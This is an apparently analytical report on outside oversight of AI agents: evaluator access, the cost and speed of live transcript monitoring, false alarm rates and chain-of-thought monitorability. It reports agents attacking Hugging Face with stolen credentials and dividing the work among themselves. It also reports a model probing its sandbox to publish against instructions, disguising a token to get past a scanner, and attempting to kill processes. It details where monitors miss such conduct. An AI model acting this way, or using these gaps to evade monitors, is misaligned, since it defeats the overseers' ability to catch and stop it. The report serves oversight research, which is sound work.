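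After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much more access. Anthropic's agreement with METR came first, in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), they have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, on narrower terms.

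OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and set out four agreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them from the evaluators' side. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Mowshowitz quotes the main terms of the agreements with METR and Goodfire, an interpretability company that studies what happens inside models as they work.

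| Arrangement | Staff and duration | Open to them | Limits | Redaction and publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October 2026 | Internal tools and systems | Not quite the full access of Anthropic's risk assessment team | No veto. Anthropic can require some redactions, and METR can disclose that it did |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only in preliminary form | Saved versions of a model, transcripts from training and testing, records from misalignment monitors | The first phase covers one training run, OpenAI's largest with reinforcement learning | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for a delay |
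| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and test results; monitoring systems and the behavior they flagged; some researchers | Free discussion only with employees OpenAI has approved | Two public reports. OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts of past runs, safety documents | OpenAI decides on every request for more | Transluce controls the report. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
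| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers, for a continuing collaboration | The internals of models | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience | Goodfire publishes findings as the work goes on, with the same scope for redactions and delays |

None of the five arrangements, as the companies and evaluators have described them, includes a live feed of agent activity. Transluce will read transcripts of earlier runs, and METR's first phase at OpenAI uses records from a single training run. Goodfire's work comes closer because its main purpose includes monitoring training runs, but it examines what happens inside the model, which wouldn't show an outsider which files an agent opened or which server it contacted.

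METR's team at Anthropic has the best chance of noticing an incident under way. Its six members can use nearly everything the company's risk assessors use, so they may well be able to open Anthropic's monitoring tools and look at current activity. Keeping continuous watch would take much more. Staffing one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people at 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. The six could fill that seat if they gave up most of their other work, but one seat would be very little for a company with so many agents at work.

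Outside assessors also have limited access to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

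Waiting a day for an interview, a nuisance in a four-month study, would use up much of the time available during an incident. The agents had the Hugging Face credentials for 19 hours before the first theft, so an outsider who saw them sharing those credentials would have needed to ask the evaluation's owner about it that same day. Outside evaluators need access to Slack for a similar reason. If responders discuss an alert there and decide to let a run continue, as they did on 27 June, an evaluator without access learns of the decision only if someone mentions it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack the access they need.

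Publication rules determine how much the public learns afterwards. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a redacted study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could report this and list, in general terms, what it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible reading, so outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation.

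Transluce's agreement doesn't let it publish results on internal-only models. That restriction would matter more in a case like July's, because Transluce couldn't publicly report findings about a prototype like the one that led the attack. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over OpenAI would know. Apollo Research has to establish anything its staff learn in conversation independently or get OpenAI to attest to it formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can publish that refusal.

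An evaluator who sees agents using another company's credentials needs permission to warn that company privately within the hour. Publishing the findings would be too slow to help a company under attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before findings are published, which is sensible for an unrepaired security flaw but should not delay a private warning.

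### What METR has asked for

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, published on 14 October, proposes how developers could work with METR to give the public better evidence about the loss of control over AI. It divides the work into three assessments. The alignment assessment would include an analysis of a developer's internal incidents and of whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. If training penalises the misbehaviour that monitors catch, a model may behave better or may only become harder to catch, and a clean record is consistent with either. The control assessment covers whether internal agents could cause serious harm undetected. The third covers how much AI is speeding up the developer's research.

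METR had already described in July what independent investigators need after an incident. According to The Decoder, they need to run every model involved and reproduce the behavior in similar situations, get complete transcripts or environments from which to reconstruct events, and interview staff. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

METR's first phase at OpenAI meets these requests fairly well for training. METR can look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. But the alignment proposal concerns a developer's incidents in general, and a study of a single training run could easily have missed the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce gets models and transcripts, but OpenAI chooses which models and tests Transluce can examine. METR's access at Anthropic is broad enough to come much closer to what it asked for.

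METR wrote the October proposal to inform the public about risk, and month-old evidence can serve that purpose. To stop an agent, an outside body would need many of the same records within minutes. A developer could give METR's assessors every transcript they want to study and still leave them unable to notice an attack before it was over.

### The objections to wider access

Transcripts from products contain people's source code, business records and private questions, and most customers never agreed to let an outside organisation read them. Privacy is therefore a strong reason not to begin by monitoring products. It is much less of a concern for agents used inside the developer, which mostly do the company's own work. A feed from OpenAI's evaluations would have covered the whole build-up to the July attack without including any customer conversations.

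For products, automated review is a partial solution. A monitor on the developer's servers reads the transcripts, and the outside body receives only alerts, each with a run ID, a time, a category and perhaps a short extract with personal details removed. People outside the company then see only a tiny fraction of the material, but they can't judge what the monitor failed to flag. They would have to measure its catch rate another way, for instance on internal runs they are allowed to read in full.

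Some business customers have contracts that require the developer to delete their prompts and the model's answers as soon as it has processed them, so the developer can't review them afterwards. In principle, a monitor could still read the text as it passes through and store nothing unless it raises an alert. But the contract would have to allow the monitor and let the developer keep a flagged run, since investigators can't reconstruct an incident from an alert alone. Alternatively, the customer could keep the transcripts on its own systems and open them after an alert. Without either arrangement, any figure for coverage should count these customers as not covered.

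**Trade secrets.** Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR called it very reasonable for developers to check outside reports for technical secrets, but said the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation didn't count as formal oversight because OpenAI had the legal power to block conclusions.

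Secrets could pass between developers, because METR now works inside two direct rivals and its staff can't unlearn what they have read. The developers try to prevent this by keeping the work on their own premises and equipment. OpenAI's protocols also provide for declaring conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. An evaluator could also assign separate staff to each company. Secrecy is a better reason to redact reports than to refuse a feed. An alert that an agent is using a stolen credential discloses almost nothing about how the developer trains its models, and nobody has to publish it.

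A body that collected transcripts from several developers would be a new target for thieves, because it would hold their passwords, unrepaired security flaws and confidential code. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that thieves stole one of its API keys in March and ran up a large bill on public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Anthropic now imposes security requirements on outside evaluators. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* explains that outside testing creates another security boundary for the developer to worry about.

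If the developer keeps the records, nobody has to build this store, but the outside body then depends on the systems it is supposed to watch. The agents that stole secrets on OpenAI's network on 19 July might have been able to reach a monitor that ran there and kept its credentials in the usual place. The developer could also reduce the data in the feed or switch it off, and the outside body might not notice.

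A compromise would keep the transcripts on the premises and send out only what the outside body needs to check them:

1. The harness copies each entry, as it is written, to a store that neither agents nor ordinary staff can change.
2. A monitor reads the copy there and sends its alerts to the developer and the outside body at the same moment.
3. An embedded evaluator opens the flagged transcript on the developer's equipment, with the linked runs and the system logs beside it.
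4. Every few minutes the store sends the outside body a count of open runs and a fingerprint of the new entries, which is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them.

Someone who broke into the outside body's systems would find alerts, counts and codes, but no source code and hardly any passwords. The outside body would notice if the feed stopped or if somebody rewrote an old entry, but it would miss a run that never reached the store, such as an evaluation launched without logging. It would therefore still need the independent list of running jobs. The arrangement would also need people near the developer's machines at all hours, or a secure remote connection that the developer was willing to trust.

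## Reading transcripts live: volume, cost and delay

A live feed helps during an incident only if something reads it about as fast as it arrives. AI models can read that fast, and a single pass over the text costs less than one might expect from its volume. Reading the text well at that speed is harder, and having enough people free to deal with what the models find is harder still.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

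The largest monitoring system that a developer has publicly described reads the work of OpenAI's own coding agents. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the system had covered tens of millions of runs in five months. If that means 30 million, it handled about 200,000 runs a day, or 140 a minute. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and chain of thought, and passed the more serious cases to human reviewers.

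OpenAI said its monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from custom set-ups and agents on local machines. That figure counts only coding traffic, so even if it is right, it could include none of the evaluations behind the July attack. In May, after inspecting four developers, METR reported that much agent activity went unreviewed.

OpenAI also said that the monitor reviewed each run within 30 minutes of its completion. That is fairly quick for a two-minute run, but an action early in a long run isn't reviewed until after the run ends. If an agent steals a password ten minutes into a six-hour run, the review may come 6 hours and 20 minutes after the theft.

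In the July attack, some agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on Sunday 12 July. If this monitor had covered them, it could have met its target by reading their transcripts at 02:00, more than 21 hours after the first theft from Hugging Face. It could have read the transcripts of the agents still running on Monday even later and still met its target.

So the March system did quick after-the-fact review. Live review would require measuring the delay from when each entry appears. A developer could promise, for instance, that a monitor reads every entry within five minutes of the agent writing it.

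### What OpenAI changed in August

OpenAI extended its monitoring twice in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that monitors now covered every use of its upcoming model Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was able to attack well-defended systems without human help. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, and a serious finding triggers a security response to review and interrupt the activity.

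Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new system that works in stages. First, detectors called activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes. (A token here is a word or piece of a word, not an access token like the one in the PocketOS run.) When a classifier detects something suspicious, it passes the case to an automated investigator, and the case can then move on to more sophisticated investigators that use more computing power. These check the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.

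OpenAI now allows 30 minutes for an alert, counted from when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, so a long run no longer postpones the alert. The target still leaves out the time between the agent's action and when the system notices it. This gap could be a few seconds if a classifier reacts to an agent's written plan for a theft. It could be many hours if the early steps look harmless until later ones make them suspicious. OpenAI gave no figure for the gap and promised a fuller account of the system.

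OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, a developer that spends $1 million a day running agents would spend about $200,000 a day monitoring them. OpenAI has accepted larger costs than that. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, partly to extend its monitoring. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

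The overhead can be as low as 20% because a model needs much less compute to read text than to write it, and because the classifiers use internal activity that the agent's model already produces. The investigators, which need more compute, run only on what earlier stages pass on. An outside body could pay for its own investigators, but it could not run the classifiers without access to the model's internals.

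### Three people and six days

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the best available measure of how much an outside team can read. The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six there between 29 July and 16 August, because the company invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

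OpenAI limited the work to seven questions. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behavior, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how far the agents would have gone in other circumstances. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. But they spoke with nine researchers in some depth and considered OpenAI forthcoming.

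Their material consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens. Suppose the average was five million tokens, or about 3.75 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read one transcript, or about six weeks of full-time work. Reading all of them would take more than 160 working years.

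The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. It searched the transcripts twelve times, each time for a particular kind of behavior, such as attacks on Hugging Face or attempts to warn a human. For each passage it picked out, it wrote an explanation and gave a rating from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports on them.

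These readers were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The investigators also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific case of this. Even so, they judged that the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

Faster AI readers eased the shortage of people to read transcripts, but they also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and there were too few people to read it all. The investigators did not have time to read much of the output from the sweeps on the agents' joint projects and team structures.

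Speed still mattered. OpenAI first let the team process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit at the team's request to 180 million and finally to 400 million. One sweep of 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each would take 2 hours and 42 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. Investigators who think of a new question during an attack may not be able to wait for the slower sweep.

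The investigators lost more time because the transcripts showed roughly when each run began and ended but not when each action happened. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to recover those times, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. A live feed can avoid this problem if the harness stamps each entry with the time.

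The report appeared on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. METR has put the cost of a rigorous two-month inquiry at more than $10 million, 25 times what the team spent on model use at OpenAI. Outsiders who begin only after an incident is known are far too slow to stop it. But much of the delay came from finding the right transcripts, establishing the times and arranging access, all of which a developer and an outside body could settle in advance.

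### The price of reading everything

METR asked for about 400 million input tokens a minute so that it could sweep through transcripts in bursts. It did not propose to read at that rate all day. The rate is still useful for working out what continuous reading might cost at the high end:

*400 million tokens × 1,440 minutes = 576 billion tokens a day*

At $1 per million tokens, this would cost $576,000 a day, or about $210 million a year. METR's $400,000 would have lasted less than 17 hours. Strong models cost more. Anthropic's 2026 list price for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS run, was $5 per million input tokens, which would raise the bill to $2.88 million a day, or just over $1 billion a year.

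A live monitor would need much less, because it reads text as agents produce it instead of working through a week's backlog in minutes. The table compares some workloads, again assuming five million tokens per run. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluation, for which the table uses 30,000.

| What a monitor reads once | Tokens | At $1 per million | At $5 per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
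| One transcript | 5 million | $5 | $25 |
| The 1,300 transcripts of the investigation | 6.5 billion | $6,500 | $32,500 |
| All 30,000 agents, for one day out of seven | 21 billion | $21,000 | $107,000 |
| 400 million tokens a minute, for one day | 576 billion | $576,000 | $2.88 million |

Reading all 30,000 agents live would take about 15 million tokens a minute, well below even the first limit that OpenAI gave the investigators. The average length is a guess, and most of those agents never joined the message board, so their runs may have been shorter. On these figures, a developer that can pay for this many agents could probably also pay for a model to read everything they wrote once.

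The table leaves out the monitor's output, however, which usually costs more per token than input. One reading may also not be enough, because a live monitor needs earlier entries as context. If it rereads a transcript from the beginning after every 10,000 new tokens, then by the time the transcript reaches one million tokens, the monitor has made 100 checks and processed 50.5 million tokens, about 50 times the transcript's length.

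The monitor can avoid most of this work by carrying forward a short summary and reading only the new entries. But the summary may leave out a detail that matters later. If an agent finds a stray password at step 3 and uses it at step 300, the login will look ordinary to a monitor whose summary omitted the discovery. A developer can also store the model's processing of earlier entries and reuse it, which preserves the detail and costs less than reading the entries again.

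An outside body would struggle to pay these bills. If the developer pays instead, as OpenAI did for the investigators, it could withdraw the money at an inconvenient moment. An agreement that sets the outside body's budget as a share of what the developer spends on running agents would lower this risk. The budget would also grow with the number of agents, so the outside body would not have to ask for more each time the developer launched a larger experiment.

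### Ways to read less

A cheap filter can read everything and pass only the suspicious parts to a stronger model. If the filter costs a twentieth as much as the stronger model to run on the same text, and passes on 2% of it, the two together cost 7% of what the stronger model would cost alone. But the system now catches an incident only if both of them flag it. If the filter passes on 80% of incidents and the stronger model recognizes 90% of those, the system catches 72%.

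The investigation at OpenAI shows how much a filter can miss. For the first two visits, OpenAI chose about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains or of the weaknesses the agents had exploited. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack to an agent in their set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

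For the third visit, OpenAI searched for transcripts that mentioned the location of the message board. The agents in this larger set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This text search also took little compute, and it worked because everyone knew by then where the board was. A monitor running on 8 July would not have had that location to search for.

Reading a random sample of runs also reduces the load, and it works well for behavior that many agents share. More than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours of the first message. If each of their transcripts contained a recognizable sign, a monitor that read 1% of runs would have had about a 40% chance of seeing that sign at least once, and one that read 5% would have had about a 92% chance. But when a single agent causes the harm, as at PocketOS, a monitor that reads 5% of runs has a 95% chance of missing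 it.

Reading a random sample of the runs a filter discards is also a good way to check the filter, but the sample has to be large. If reviewers read 3,000 discarded runs and find no incident, they can be 95% confident that the true rate among discarded runs is below about one in 1,000. In a system that handles 200,000 runs a day, the filter could still be missing nearly 200 incidents a day.

A monitor could also read only risky actions, such as deleting data, sending files out or using a credential, and skip the searching and reading that fill much of a coding agent's transcript. This saves a lot of work, but the early signs are often in the parts it skips. At PocketOS, it would have skipped the agent's search through unrelated files and read only the request to delete the database. In July, agents could post on the message board using only the permissions they needed to install software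 packages, so a list of risky actions might well have left the board out. The monitor can partly compensate by reading the earlier entries whenever it finds a risky action, but by then it may be too late to respond.

Signals from inside the model avoid much of the delay. An activation classifier runs at every token as the model writes, so it can flag a problem before the agent has finished requesting a tool call. But it recognizes only the kinds of activity its makers built it to detect, and its score doesn't explain what the agent is doing. It also inspects one model at a time, so it could easily miss a plan that agents have split among themselves into parts that each look harmless.

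OpenAI's staged design sensibly uses classifiers on internal signals as a cheap first filter. Its weak point is this first stage, because the later investigators examine only the runs that the classifiers flag, and OpenAI gave no catch rate for the classifiers. An outside body with a small budget for reading transcripts could probably learn the most from a random sample of the runs that the classifiers did not flag.

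### When the reader falls behind

A monitor that is slightly too slow gets further behind the longer it runs. If entries arrive 10% faster than it can read them, it will be an hour behind after ten hours. A monitor that can handle the average load may still fail on the busiest day, such as the Saturday of the attack on Hugging Face.

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models can read a live stream of system logs. In 34 tasks, the models had to find faults in running applications, such as a program that keeps using more memory. The logs arrived in pieces covering at most one second or about 1,000 characters.

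One of the models, Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B, at first did very badly. It reasoned at length about oddities that had nothing to do with the task, fell behind the stream and got fewer than 10% of the tasks right. The researchers then added a paragraph to its instructions, telling it to consider only problems with resource use and to limit its reasoning so that it could keep up. With this paragraph in place, they compared four set-ups:

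| Set-up | Tasks answered correctly | Model steps used | Share of the log that had arrived when it answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only after the whole log | 62% | 8,452 | 100% |
| Can answer early | 47% | 6,641 | 59% |
| Can answer early and skip pieces | 26% | 3,686 | 66% |
| Reads new pieces while still reasoning about earlier ones | 56% | 3,837 | 55% |

Letting the model skip pieces made it much cheaper to run but reduced its correct answers by almost half, compared with the set-up that could only answer early. A smaller model in the same family fell from 44% correct to 9%. Reading and reasoning in parallel worked much better. It took less than half as many steps as waiting for the whole log, gave an answer after little more than half of the log, and solved only two fewer tasks out of 34.

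The models in this test were small, and a memory leak is easier to define than misconduct by an agent. With 34 tasks, a gap of two could be due to chance. The drop below 10% is still a useful warning. The model failed by reasoning too much about the wrong things, and a monitor of agents will encounter plenty of odd but harmless behavior.

The remedy is also harder to apply to agents. Yakushev and colleagues knew what kind of fault they were looking for and could tell the model to ignore everything else. A monitor told to look only for stolen credentials would probably have kept up with the July agents, but it might have missed the message board in the two days before the agents found any credentials. It would be better to use narrow, fast monitors on every run, with a slower monitor reading afterwards under broader instructions. An hour's delay in the broad monitor is acceptable when an incident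 takes days to develop.

### People to answer the alerts

The monitors' alerts go to people, who have to work in shifts. Staffing one post around the clock takes at least 4.2 people, or nearly five if each works 46 weeks a year.

The number of reviewers a developer needs depends mainly on the number of alerts. Suppose there are 200,000 runs a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes to judge each alert. If the monitor flags one run in 1,000, it raises 200 alerts a day, which take 33 hours to judge. The developer then needs two people on duty at all times, and a staff of at least nine to cover the shifts. If the monitor flags one run in 100, it raises 2,000 alerts a day, and the developer needs 14 people on duty and a staff of about 59. A small change in how readily the monitor raises an alert can therefore affect costs more than a change in the price of tokens.

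Alerts also arrive in bunches. If each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had set off one alert, judging them separately would have taken 117 hours. No ordinary shift of reviewers could finish that in the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm. The system therefore has to group alerts that share a file, a credential or a target, so that the reviewer receives one case with 700 transcripts attached.

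If serious alerts are rare, staff can be on call at home, which is how many security teams cover the night. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams for its highest-priority alerts. On-call cover is much cheaper than a night shift, but the time staff take to wake up, log in and understand the case comes out of the same 30 minutes. It also stops working if the pager goes off several times a night, because tired people start to assume the next alert is false too.

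An outside body could recheck only the most serious alerts and a random sample of the rest, which one person on duty might manage for a single developer. But if it keeps a separate team for each company to protect that company's secrets, the same person can't cover several companies. Staffing one post around the clock for each of four developers would take 17 people on 40-hour weeks, or 19 allowing for holidays.

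## Telling an incident from ordinary work

A monitor can read everything in time and still fail to bring an incident to anyone's attention. Incidents are rare and agents do many odd but harmless things, so even if a monitor correctly clears nearly all harmless runs, most of its alarms will be false.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose agents complete a million runs a day, and ten of them contain an incident. A monitor catches 90% of the incidents and falsely flags 0.1% of the other runs.

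*real incidents flagged: 10 × 90% = 9*

*harmless runs flagged: 999,990 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000*

Fewer than one alert in 100 is a real incident. Judging the alerts at ten minutes each takes 168 hours a day, so seven people have to be on duty at all times. A reviewer who gets through 48 alerts in an eight-hour shift will see a real incident less than once every two shifts, and could easily start closing alerts too quickly.

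A better catch rate would hardly change this. Catching all ten incidents instead of nine would add one true alert, and there would still be a thousand false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 100, to about nine in a million.

The usual remedy is a second filter, a stronger model that rereads the flagged runs. The table is based on the assumption that this filter forwards 90% of the real incidents it receives and 5% of the false alarms.

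| Set-up | Real incidents that reach people | False alarms that reach people | Review time per day | Incidents missed per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First monitor alone | 9 | 1,000 | 168 hours | 1 |
| First monitor, then second filter | 8.1 | 50 | 10 hours | 1.9 |
| Looser first monitor (catches 99%, flags 1% of harmless runs), then second filter | 8.9 | 500 | 85 hours | 1.1 |

The second filter cuts review time by 94% but nearly doubles the number of missed incidents, adding about 330 a year. Letting the first monitor flag more runs recovers most of them, but the second filter must then read ten times as many runs, and people must judge nearly nine times as many alerts.

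These figures are probably optimistic. The harmless runs that the first monitor wrongly flags are the ones that look most like incidents, so the second filter is also most likely to flag them wrongly, especially if the two are similar models.

The assumed rate of alerts is realistic, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on 54,218 coding tasks from the past work of the company's employees. The new model wrote the next turn of each task, and OpenAI ran its monitor on the results. The monitor flagged 34 of them, or 0.063%, at severity 3 or above, meaning behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, it flagged 73, or 0.135%. At those rates, a million runs a day would produce between about 630 and 1,350 serious flags, some of them for real violations. The monitor also flagged 13.6% of Astra's tasks at severity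 1 or 2, far too many for people to read.

Severity 4, the highest level, is for behavior that seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Outside artificial tests, every severity 4 flag so far has been false.

### Single actions and whole runs

Judging actions one at a time makes false alarms more likely, because a long run gives the monitor many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags one harmless action in 100,000, a run of 500 harmless actions has about a 0.5% chance of setting off a false alarm. A million such runs a day would produce about 5,000 false alarms.

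Single actions can also hide an incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one test, the model had to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack. The public benchmark told participants to submit results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then published its work there.

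Coding agents routinely submit code to GitHub, so a monitor could tell that this submission was wrong only by considering what the user had said at the start and the hour of probing that followed. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model disguised the token to get it past the scanner. The model stated this purpose in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, but OpenAI points out that each step could look acceptable on its own.

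OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because OpenAI had studied these failures before it built the safeguards, and it published neither a catch rate nor a false alarm rate. In one of the "low-severity" misses, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before running. A reviewer who judged the attempt instead of the result would probably have rated it more severe.

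Reviewers who can see an entire run can still disagree about whether it was an incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent in training that had to publish a post showing a particular "updated" time. The interface had no way to set the time, so the agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights that nobody had meant it to have, and used them to complete the task. OpenAI treats this as out-of-scope behavior, but admits that it often wants agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to define what is out of scope.

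### Incidents spread over many agents

In July, a monitor could have read one agent's whole run correctly and still missed the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents had divided up the work. Wijk and colleagues found that one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents picked at random had received work that traced back to it.

Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. A monitor built to catch agents cheating to pass their own tests could miss this.

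People who misuse AI can divide work the same way. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, split harmful projects into innocent-looking parts and gave each part to a fresh agent. Across nine models, this got further on average than making the same requests in one conversation, though a few models resisted it just as well.

Their detector uses an expert-written list of the components that a kind of attack requires. It permanently records each component that a user's sessions produce, and flags the user once the record covers a large enough share of the list. Harmless sessions in between can't dilute the evidence, as they might if the detector kept an average score or a short summary.

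For the July attack, the list might have included contact between isolated agents, access to the internet, possession of another company's credentials, and code running on that company's machines. But adding up components across a large group would cause false alarms. Suppose harmless agents show each of these four components in 1% of runs, independently of one another. A single agent will show all four by chance once in 100 million runs, but a group of 1,000 harmless agents will almost certainly show all four between them.

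The monitor should add up signs from different agents only when something specific links them, such as a shared credential. Like a list of risky actions, an inventory covers only the kinds of attack its authors thought of.

Some signs of an incident can be seen only by comparing many transcripts. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the attacking model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't, had risen sharply.

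### How much the chain of thought reveals

An agent's chain of thought can show what its actions leave unclear, such as whether it broke a rule by mistake or on purpose. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) showed that a weaker model could read a stronger model's reasoning and catch it cheating on coding tasks. A few months later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called such monitoring a new but fragile opportunity.

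OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tried to measure how far monitors can rely on this reasoning. The suite has 13 evaluations with 24 environments, of three types:

- *Intervention.* The researchers change something in the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- *Process.* The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to find evidence that the model used one of them.
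- *Outcome-property.* The researchers can check what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to notice.

The score is the catch rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly clears, so random guessing scores 0.25. Guan, Wang and colleagues chose this measure in *Monitoring Monitorability* because it doesn't depend on how common misbehavior is. It is therefore good for comparing models but a poor guide to how many false alarms people would have to check. A monitor that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.98, yet it would raise about 10,000 false alarms on a million runs with ten incidents.

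Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use reduced monitorability only slightly. The tests covered models from the GPT-5 generation and earlier.

In January 2026, METR published early results from a different kind of test, in which an agent had to carry out an assigned task and secretly complete a second one that the monitor didn't know about. When GPT-5 completed the hidden task, monitors caught it 52% of the time from its actions and outputs alone, and 80% of the time when they could also read its reasoning. Access to the reasoning made much less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of it, or because monitors caught that model so often even without it.

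METR set its monitors to flag 5% of innocent runs. This is a sensible setting for comparing monitors on a small set of tasks, but on a million runs a day it would produce 50,000 false alarms and require nearly 350 reviewers on duty at all times. A live service would have to flag fewer innocent runs, which would presumably lower the catch rates too.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's system card of September 2026, Astra's chain of thought is substantially less informative than that of earlier models. It is often shorter, sometimes empty, and more likely to omit the evidence a monitor needs. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes there. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before release, found the same trend.

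| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obeys instructions about how to write its chain of thought, at medium length (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys such instructions in the institute's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of math problem it solves half the time without written reasoning, in human working time (institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| How often a monitor reading the chain of thought catches deliberately wrong answers, when the model has orders to hide them (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

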